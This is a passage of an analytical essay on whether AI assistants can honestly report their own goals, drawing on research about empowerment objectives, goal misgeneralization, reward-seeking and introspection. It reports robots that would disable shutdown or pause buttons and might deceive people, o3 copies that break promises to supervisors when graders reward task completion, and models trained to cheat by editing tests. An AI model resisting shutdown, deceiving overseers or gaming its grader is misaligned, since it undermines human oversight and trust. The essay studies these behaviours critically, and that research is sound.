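The claim that such an assistant helps people can be about its effects or its purpose. The claim about effects has some support. People landed more often with the copilot trained on the bonus, and simulated programmers solved more problems with the coding assistant. An engineer could honestly have the copilot tell a new player, "People who fly with me tend to land more often."

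As a statement about purpose, it suggests that the assistant has some idea of the goal and would change course if it learned that idea was wrong. The bonus, the kitchen reward and the coding threshold contain no such idea. The copilot earned points for landing at the player's site, and it may have picked up clues about the site from the key presses, but it could succeed without them. Du and colleagues also tested it with a simulated pilot that never pressed a key, so the controls gave no sign of what the pilot intended. The lander still came down successfully in 9.7% of rounds, compared with 5.9% for a copilot trained without the bonus.

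For the kitchen assistant, a theorem sets a lower bound on the user's average reward. The proof shows that, over a long enough horizon, a person's influence on the future cannot exceed what their actions reveal about the reward they want. Their actions can reveal a lot only if they are gaining a fair amount of reward. So a high influence score means that people are acting on their wishes with some success, on average over all the wishes they might have.

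*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that the argument needs a correction term when people's wishes depart from the uniform distribution the theorem assumes. The term favours the states people are more likely to want, so writing it requires knowledge of what people want, which the method was supposed to do without. Because of the entropy limit, the more predictable people are in each state, the lower their effective empowerment can be and the lower the guaranteed reward. Someone who knows exactly what they want and always pursues it in the same way gets almost no guarantee.

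Ellis and colleagues cite some evidence from another setting, a study of language models carrying out tasks on the web, in which effective empowerment was highly correlated with success. This makes it plausible that more influence goes with more success, but it doesn't show that an assistant that raises a user's influence will thereby help with the task the user has in mind.

### The people that "you" leaves out

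All three answers mention only the user. Someone has to choose whose control the assistant should increase. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that changing a sign would make the assistant reduce a person's control, perhaps to handicap a political opponent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies what happens when nobody intends to reduce anyone's control, but an assistant works for one person while someone else is nearby.

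It defines the harm by a comparison. Let J(trained) be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later moments counting less, while the trained assistant is at work. Let J(random) be the same sum with an assistant that picks its actions at random. The bystander's disempowerment is

D = J(random) − J(trained)

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero.

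A theorem gives a condition under which the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less empowerment than the random assistant would. An action is a trade-off if, compared with the random assistant, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If the trained assistant puts extra weight η on such actions over an episode, they lower the bystander's empowerment by at least ηδ. If everything else the assistant does differently raises it by at most ε, and ηδ is larger than ε, the bystander loses overall. With η = 4, δ = 0.5 bits and ε = 1.5 bits, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits. This is close to bookkeeping, since the condition already requires the losses to outweigh the gains. But it does place the cause in the assistant's behaviour, since a narrow passage harms nobody unless the assistant keeps blocking it.

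The researchers generated 400 five-by-five grids with walls, boxes, a user and a bystander. In each grid, they trained one assistant on the user's empowerment and another on the user's success in reaching a goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although their appendix lists the user's goal among this assistant's observations. The table gives the share of grids in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

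| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistant has both the lowest and the highest rates, so the objective matters a lot once an assistant has enough power over its surroundings. The differences between the two objectives are statistically significant only in the last two rows. The researchers suspect that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant maximizing empowerment had less reason to freeze them.

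The assistants did harm in different ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left a box where it trapped the bystander in a corner, because freeing the bystander never benefited the user.

That last case depends heavily on the comparison with a random assistant, which shifts boxes by accident and will sometimes free a trapped bystander. An assistant that leaves the box alone therefore counts as disempowering the bystander, even if they are no worse off than they would be with no assistant. The generator is also designed to start the user where boxes can trap them, so the percentages describe these grids, not the likely rate in homes or offices. The text defines effective empowerment by how people actually behave, but the algorithm moves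 everyone at random for three steps and records where each person ends up. A bystander's fixed habits would not lower measured empowerment, so the entropy limit based on their usual choices doesn't apply to it.

The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. They used 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. Assistants trained for the user alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, bystanders earned more reward for reaching goals, but users earned significantly less. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

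So an accurate answer from the original assistant would have to include something like "I don't consider how this affects other people." The assistant with the joint objective would have to warn its user that it sometimes gives up some of the user's success to preserve someone else's control.

### The case for making everyone's power the objective

None of this rules out power as an objective, and some researchers think it would be safer than the alternatives. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) argues that a capable AI system should increase the power of people in general instead of pursuing an estimate of what they want. People's wants change, and the same behaviour often fits several different wants, so an estimate may well be wrong. A system that pursues a wrong estimate hard can do serious damage. The paper's robot maximizes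 only "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has missed something important.

Heitzig and Potham's way of adding up power protects people who have little of it. The robot calculates 2^(−W) for each person, where W is that person's power in bits, and tries to keep the sum low. Two people with one binary choice each give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's number rises to 1, so the sum stays above 1 however much power the other gains. The protection is weaker in a larger group. Three people with one binary choice each give 1.5, and the robot could lower that sum by taking away one person's last choice and giving each of the others more than four options. In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham show that replacing 2^(−W) with 2^(−ξW) and raising ξ strengthens the protection.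 At ξ = 2, no gain to three others can make up for one person losing their last choice.

The later paper also derives some behaviour that users would probably welcome. Because the robot takes human error into account, it limits how many options it offers. For someone whose consistency β is 2, the best menu has about six items. The robot also has a reason to check its orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. By the paper's formula, the discounted probability that the person gets what they meant is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking a second time lowers it slightly. The robot would also gain from publicly committing to how it will respond to each command, because people could then plan better.

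In a small test reported in the 2025 paper, a robot treated every open square of a grid as a possible goal for a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

A robot that plans with this measure could describe its formula in the present tense, because it would calculate people's power while deciding what to do. "I try to keep many goals within many people's reach" would be a fair summary, but it would leave out some awkward consequences that Heitzig and Potham list. The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, since people would lose its help for good, and it might disable a pause button if it expected people to use it too often. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts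 to make the approach fail, partly because a convenient but inaccurate model of the world could make the robot's plans look more empowering than they are.

The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another. If two people would cooperate only because each wrongly expected the other to, the deception could raise their measured power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot when people's beliefs about each other's behaviour differ from its own predictions. This penalty would discourage the robot from lying about other people, but it doesn't cover what people believe about the robot's own aims.

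## Whether a trained model has a goal it could report

The accurate descriptions of the copilot and the kitchen assistant relied on the training code and on tests of what the code produced. Someone using a chat assistant has neither, and usually just asks the assistant. A sceptic might argue that the question has no answer:

1. An honest statement of what one is optimizing reports a fact about oneself.
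2. A system without an explicitly represented goal has no such fact to report.
3. So the system has nothing to be honest about.

The lack of an explicit goal doesn't by itself show that there is no fact about what an assistant optimizes. If there were no such fact, the assistant could make any claim about its aims without being dishonest, which would be convenient for developers. The thermostat's rule doesn't mention a purpose, but it is still a fact that the heater will come on if somebody opens a window in January. Evidence about what a trained model optimizes could come from at least three places: the record of its training, its behaviour when circumstances change, and the computations inside it.

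In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the training objective. The mesa-objective is a learned goal that the trained system itself uses to choose between options. The behavioural objective is the goal that an observer would attribute to the system after watching what it does. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle effectively, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

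By this strict standard, the sceptic is right about any trained system that does no such search, because that system has no mesa-objective. It still has a training objective, and its behaviour may be easy to describe as pursuing some goal.

### What the training record can establish

A developer can look up the training objective, but needs a further argument to conclude that the model pursues it. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* disputes that step. In the usual algorithms, the reward is a number that determines which of the system's computations become stronger. A robot that earns reward for tidying up becomes more likely to repeat the computations that came just before the reward, and those computations might have nothing to do with reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of such a computation: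 if a trash detector activates near the centre of the visual field, grab the trash with a particular motor routine. A robot could earn a great deal of reward with a few hundred rules like this one. Turner's argument doesn't rule out that some systems will come to pursue reward, but the use of reward in training isn't by itself evidence that they do.

Training can also strengthen tendencies that the reward never mentions. Suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of every answer by a weight w, which is larger for answers that earned more, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery. The average of s then changes by

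Δ(average s) = Cov(w, s) / (average w)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. This is the simplest form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The trait needn't cause the reward. It only has to turn up more often in the answers that earn it.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and 70% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. Training rewards only correctness, and each step gives correct answers a weight of 1.1 and incorrect ones a weight of 1. After one step, the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 20.3%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 92% after 200 steps.

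*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a policy small enough to write out as a table, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward function included neither.

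The training record does contain a fact about what the model was trained to do, but a model that truthfully says "I was trained to give correct answers" leaves out that its training also rewarded flattery.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues used it for the best-known demonstration of this problem, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on many levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they often went past the coin to the end of the level.

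Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar circumstances but uses them for something other than what its designers intended. In one of their experiments, reaching a coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the coin. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

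Suppose one of these agents could have described its aim before anyone moved the coin. "I'm trying to get the coin" would have matched the reward function and everything the agent had done so far. But the agent already had a tendency to run past a coin in the wrong place, so "I go right" would have been a better answer, even if the agent contained no representation of a goal. The sceptic's second premise looks wrong here, because what a system would do if circumstances changed is a fact about the system, and that fact can make one description of its aim more accurate than another.

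Such facts are hard to learn in advance because someone has to think of the right change to test. Moving the coin separates "reach the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from "keep going until a wall stops you". Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have started to look for regularities. They took agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence, with more than 100 different training histories, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behavior in these environments, so an agent may pursue whatever stood out during training, whether or not the designers cared about it.

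### Why behaviour fits more than one goal

Even a complete list of what an agent would do in every possible situation doesn't reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They split an agent into a reward R, which it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour, so that its policy is p(R). An observer sees only the policy. Now define a second planner p′ that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so p′(R) = p(−R). Then

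p′(−R) = p(R)

An agent that wants to go right and reliably does so behaves exactly like an agent that wants to go left but always goes right by mistake, or one that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule for going right. Rearranging the coins and walls won't distinguish them, because all three have the same policy everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out absurd ones like the bungling agent, because some absurd combinations of goals and ways of planning are about as simple as any that fit the behavior. An observer has to add assumptions about how the agent plans. People do this all the time with one another, for example when they assume that someone walking to the fridge wants something in it.

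Behavioural evidence can never rule out the sceptic's claim that "it wants nothing and follows a rule". But this claim makes the same predictions as "it wants to go right", and predictions may be most of what a user needs from the answer.

MacDermott and colleagues built a measure around prediction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, published in 2024. They ask how much better an observer could predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a candidate goal U, they imagine agents that choose actions by the exp(βQ) rule from the theorem about effective empowerment, where Q is now how well the agent can expect to do on U after an action. They pick the β that fits the real agent best. For an agent that makes a series of choices, the score is

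MEG(U) = max over β of the expected value of Σₜ [ log₂ π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log₂(1/nₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the action the real agent takes in state sₜ, π_β(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the imagined agent would take it, and nₜ is the number of actions available. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. A score of zero means the goal doesn't help predict the agent's actions. The highest possible score, Σₜ log₂ nₜ, means the goal predicts every action with certainty.

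Take a stripped-down CoinRun in which the agent makes one choice, left or right, so the highest score is 1 bit.

| Where the coin is | What the agent does | Score for "reach the coin" | Score for "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | Always goes right | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Left or right, equally often | Always goes right | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Left or right, equally often | Goes to the coin 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

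The tie in the top row is the problem that Langosco and colleagues found, and it disappears once the coin moves. The 0.53 bits in the bottom row show that goal-directedness can be a matter of degree. An assistant with that score could report that it usually goes for the coin and how reliably it does so.

The result depends on which goals the observer tries. If "do exactly what this agent does" counts as a goal, any agent whose behaviour never varies gets the maximum score, so the candidate goals have to be about outcomes in the world. The score also applies only to the situations averaged over. A thermostat would score very highly for the goal "keep the room near 70 degrees". MacDermott and colleagues accept such results because they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating goals as whatever makes a system's behaviour predictable. Anyone who thinks a real goal must be represented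 inside the system will want more evidence than a high score.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The problem of the coin and the wall also arises in language models. A grader, the automatic process that scores a model's outputs, usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that follows the grader usually looks the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information that the model acts on as though it were true.

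Telling the model in its prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well. A capable model may not believe it, or may realize that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so, so its apparent loyalty to users came from a concern with grading.

The researchers instead fine-tuned models on invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy of a model learned from documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of these documents. The documents described only what the grader and users preferred, not how an AI model responded, because the copies might have simply imitated that response.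 Other researchers had already used invented documents to train a model to exploit a reward model's biases.

It took two conflicting preferences to get a clear result. In early trials, documents described the wishes of one party only, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and switched to comprehensions. With opposed preferences, the model has to side with someone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines the result as

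grader gap = rate(f, if the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't) − rate(f, if the other party prefers f and the grader doesn't)

where f is a feature such as comprehensions. If one copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties, or that both pull on it equally hard.

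To check the method, the researchers trained adapters that made an open model, gpt-oss-120b, try to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps identified the correct party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the results for the user-pleasing model were less clear and leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

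They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. The grader's average advantage over the three other parties on comprehensions was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating versions seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

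The main experiment used four saved copies of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and a fictional EU law grew as training went on, though the growth was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. The gaps changed much less when two of the other parties were in conflict in the documents.

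Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task that it could complete only with that tool. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
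|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late copy already broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion did not make it less honest, but the opposite belief made it much more honest. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to regulators, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

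When the late copy believes that the grader rewards honesty, it keeps its promise about nine times in ten. If a user asked, the answer "I nearly always keep my promises" would fit that record. But "I nearly always keep my promises when I think the grader rewards it" would be a much better guide to what the model will do after its beliefs change. The second answer is better because the model's promise-keeping depends on what it believes about the grader. That is true even though nobody wrote either answer into the model and it may be unable to produce the better one.

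The gap does not establish that the late copy's goal is reward. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and they note that a model might reason about graders when it writes code but follow simpler habits in conversation. Their definition also covers both a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other aim. Both would produce the same gap, though a user would probably want to know which kind they were using. The gap also compares only the parties named in the documents, and something else, perhaps OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, could matter more than any of them.

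The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the model may not have learned what the documents were meant to teach it. Højmark and colleagues had warned about the second possibility. They revised their own documents many times before the method worked reliably, and a model that fails to recall what it learned from them looks the same as one that isn't sensitive to the grader. I don't expect every model trained by reinforcement to resemble the late o3, but the o3 result is hard to explain without some sensitivity to the grader.

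### Why varied training may favour a general aim

If some models end up with a set of habits and others with something more like a goal, the difference might come from the range of tasks they trained on. A rule such as "grab the trash in the centre of view" helps with one task, while "work out what earns reward here, then do that" could help with every task.

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a small mathematical model. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it uses methods specific to the task. Each kind's success rate improves with practice, and whichever kind succeeds more often becomes more common. On a single task, reasoning about reward can come to dominate if it starts out more successful and the task-specific methods don't catch up too quickly. It can also come to dominate after starting out less successful if it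 improves fast enough.

Training on more tasks favors general reasoning over task-specific methods because practice with general reasoning carries over between tasks. Suppose training allows 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the tasks. A method that works on only one task gets at most 1,000 attempts of practice if there are 10 tasks, and at most 10 if there are 1,000. Reasoning that works on every task can learn from all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the model's simulations, reasoning about reward became dominant once there were enough different tasks, even when it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more tasks it needed, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the required number of tasks by about the same factor.

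This holds only if reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific methods do. The model also assumes that improving at one approach never helps with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. A system can also earn a high reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorizing a good action for every training situation.

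*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on real training runs. Researchers could use measurements like these to test whether variety in training has the effect that *Physics of RL* proposes.

If variety does have that effect, the sceptic's argument is strongest for narrowly trained systems such as the lander copilot and weakens as training becomes broader. A model trained on thousands of kinds of task is more likely to have one strategy that explains much of its behaviour, and so more likely to have something worth calling a goal. But the goal that varied training favours may be unintended and hard to name. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several things such a model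 might care about, and that neighbouring motivations are at least comparably plausible but carry different risks. A model that said "I try to get high reward" could therefore be close to the truth but still mislead people about the risks it poses.

### What the inside of a model can add

Since behaviour cannot establish what goal a system has, researchers also examine its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues collect findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal numbers found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers that indicate whether some feature is present. The probes distinguished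 environments that were easy to exploit for reward from those that were not, and did so more clearly as training went on.

A model can represent its grader without having the goal of satisfying it. The CoinRun agent may well represent the coin and still run past it, and a person can know what an examiner likes without caring. Showing that the representation affects behaviour requires an intervention. When the researchers shifted Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it received less reward. So the representation helped determine the model's actions, at least during training.

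A model like that does have a fact to report, even by the sceptic's own standard, because something explicit inside it affects what it does. But what the model writes won't necessarily reflect it. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the copies of o3 reasoned in writing about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, while 39% to 42% ended with an action aimed at the grader, so some of those actions must have come without any written mention of it. Whether models can describe their own preferences accurately has to be tested separately.

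Some systems have no representation of a goal, and their behaviour doesn't fit any one goal well, only a large collection of habits. Even these systems, which the sceptic's argument seems to fit best, can make true or false claims about themselves. One such claim is "I don't have a single goal, but I tend to finish code that looks predictable". Another is "my goal is to help you", which would be false if the system had only habits.

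## What it takes for a statement about oneself to be honest

A claim such as "my goal is to help you" can be false without being a lie. People often misjudge their own motives and describe them wrongly in good faith. A speaker can also describe itself falsely without ever having had a view on the matter, which may be the usual case with language models.

### Saying what is true and saying what one believes

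According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), someone lies, on the traditional definition, when they make a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, when he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade really is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there.

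A speaker can also mislead with a statement that is true and sincere. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. He has, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call her answer a palter. The lander copilot could palter by announcing, "I earned points for landing between the flags." That is true, but a player would probably conclude that the copilot knows where the flags are. Honesty in the full sense means asserting what one believes and not trying to mislead, so it rules out palters as well as lies.

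Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, use a narrower definition of honesty that leaves out the intention to mislead, and they separate it from two other properties. For every statement S:

- A truthful system states S only if S is true.
- An honest system states S only if it believes S.
- An undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. Honesty alone gives no such guarantee. (The encyclopedia uses "truthful" differently, for a statement that the speaker believes.)

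Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, because people can check a statement against the world without working out what the system believes. Most of that advantage disappears when the statement is about the system itself. To check "I am trying to help you", people have to find out what the system is trying to do, which is about as hard as finding out what it believes.

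It isn't obvious what would count as a belief in such a system. Evans and colleagues expect a good method to attribute beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently, and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. Suppose a chatbot tells users "I write short functions", but leaves room for long ones when it plans a program. The statement doesn't fit anything else the chatbot does, so by these criteria the chatbot probably doesn't believe it.

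Rewarding honesty can also give a system false beliefs. If training rewards both a false statement and agreement between statements and beliefs, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. For example, users like to hear "I only want what is best for you", and a model that had learned to believe this about itself would pass any test of sincerity even if it were false.

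In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a speaker who is neither honest nor lying. He argues that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. Training an assistant on human ratings could produce something similar, since raters may prefer a reassuring self-description and the training need not depend on whether it is accurate. Evans and colleagues would call such a falsehood a lie, even without any belief or intention behind it, if training had strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little pressure towards truth. But "bullshit" seems to describe these cases better than "lie" does.

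They also suggest recognizing such statements by comparing what the speaker says across many slightly different situations. A lie in their sense varies with what would benefit the speaker and hardly at all with the facts. To test a self-description, an engineer could retrain the assistant to pursue a different aim and ask it again. If the answer stays the same, the aim probably didn't produce it.

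### Being right for the right reason

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reserves the word "introspection" for a model's reports about itself that are both faithful and grounded. A report is faithful if it matches how the model behaves, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes.

Two coding assistants might both weigh speed heavily when choosing between software libraries, and both tell users "I care most about speed". In the first, the same internal number sets the weight of speed in its choices and feeds the part that writes the answer. The second learned the sentence from a product page. Both reports are faithful, but only the first is grounded, because it depends on the internal number. If an engineer lowers the weight of speed in both assistants, the first assistant's answer will change along with its choices, while the second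 will keep repeating the sentence from the product page.

A confabulation is a sincere and plausible account of one's reasons that does not come from those reasons. Confabulations are often wrong, but they can be right. Atkinson and colleagues allow for a "correct confabulator", a model that reports its preferences accurately through a mechanism unrelated to its choices. Its reports are accurate only until something changes its preferences.

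For preferences that can be written as numerical weights, one measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the weights a model reports and the weights that best explain its choices. This measure doesn't depend on what the developer wanted, so a model that learned the wrong preferences and reports them correctly counts as faithful. It also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its real size would get a perfect score.

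A statement about oneself can be honest without being correct or coming from introspection. After a doctor measures her blood pressure, a patient who tells a friend that it is high is being honest, even though she can't feel it and even if the doctor's instrument was faulty. She would be misleading her friend if she claimed to feel it. Similarly, "my developer reports that I favour speed" and "I notice that I favour speed" may be equally accurate, but they give different sources for the information, and an honest self-report also has to give the right source.

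### Four speakers

Suppose the developer of the lander copilot displays the caption "I keep your options open" during the flight. The network that fires the engines produces no words and has no view about the caption. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people can lie to each other through things that aren't people, such as by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine, and can lie to a general audience in an advertisement. The caption is likewise the developer's statement, although the word "I" makes it look like the copilot's. It is honest if the developer believes it and isn't trying to mislead anyone, and truthful if it fits what the copilot does.

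A caption can become false without anyone lying. If the developer increases the bonus for control until the copilot hovers, but forgets to change a caption that reads "I help you land", the caption becomes what Evans and colleagues call a negligent falsehood. They use the term for a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when it was feasible to find that out. A few test flights would have revealed the error here, and the developer is responsible for it.

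A chatbot that recites its developer's published values is harder to judge, because the model itself produces the words. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new statement of such values, called a constitution, for its Claude models. The company wrote it primarily for Claude and uses it at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to generate training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic cautions readers that there is a gap between what it intends and how the models behave.

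OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it writes mainly for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how OpenAI's models behave now. Training may not have caught up with the latest text, may accidentally teach the wrong thing, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give correct answers in training for unintended reasons, much as the CoinRun agent reached the coin by going right.

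OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revision, dated 29 October 2026, that arranges the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, reported that OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the revision.

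A chatbot that tells a user "my developer wants me to be honest" is therefore saying something true. "I value honesty" is a bigger claim, true only if the model acts accordingly. A chatbot might also misstate what its developer has written. OpenAI's Model Spec says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously, so a ChatGPT model that said "my goal is to benefit humanity" would be claiming a goal that OpenAI meant to keep for itself. The Spec also makes commitments about OpenAI's own intentions, such as optimizing answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A chatbot can repeat that promise, but it may know no more about whether the company keeps it than anyone else who has read the document.

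A model that recites "I value honesty" is being honest if it believes the statement. If the statement also predicts how the model acts when nobody has asked about its values, it is reasonable to say the model believes it. If the model says it only when asked about its values, Frankfurt's description is closer. The statement is not grounded merely because one training document shaped both it and the model's behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues look for a shared *proximal* cause, something at work inside the model that drives both. A training document is a much more distant cause, and later training could change the behaviour without changing the statement.

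Evans and colleagues assign responsibility for an AI system's falsehoods based on where they originate. The fault may lie with a developer whose system doesn't reliably aim at the truth, or with a principal (someone who instructs the system), such as a business that tells a chatbot to misdescribe itself. If an outside source gave the system misleading information, probably nobody was negligent. A developer that writes a description of a model and trains the model on it should usually be held responsible when the model repeats it.

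They also give the example of a company spokesperson who believes what she tells the public, but other staff know it is false. We might say the company has lied even though she hasn't. A developer would be in that company's position if its own tests showed that a model worked for its grader's approval, while the model sincerely told users that it cared only about them.

Another way for a model to learn about itself is to read its own outputs. It might look through fifty programs it has written, notice that most of the functions are short, and report, "Judging by my past work, I prefer short functions." This report is honest if the model believes its conclusion and did base it on its past work. Whether the conclusion is true depends on the sample. For example, a CoinRun agent that could read the record of its training levels might well conclude, mistakenly, that it wanted the coin.

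The transcript a model uses to describe itself might not be its own. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any language model can receive another model's conversation and continue as if it had been the speaker. It would then describe someone else in the first person. If another person supplied the wrong transcript, that person is mostly responsible for the mistake. But if the developer trained the model to present inferences from a transcript as direct knowledge of itself, the developer is responsible for that.

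A model is in the best position to be honest when its report is grounded, meaning that it comes from the process it describes, but grounding doesn't guarantee honesty. A grounded report can be wrong. A fuel gauge with its scale printed upside down is still connected to the tank, but its reading is wrong unless the tank is half full. A grounded report can also be incomplete. A shopping assistant could report the weight it gives to price by reading the number that guides its choices, without mentioning that it also favours its developer's products. If it left this out to mislead the user, it would be paltering.

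There is a good case for calling a report honest when it is both grounded and faithful. The state that produces the report also helps produce the behaviour and predicts it, which is roughly what Evans and colleagues expect of a belief. Atkinson and colleagues found signs of such a shared mechanism in models with simple, artificial preferences. The developer would still be answerable for what the model told people, because a court can't hold the model personally liable as it could an employee.

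### Can a model introspect by reading its own words?

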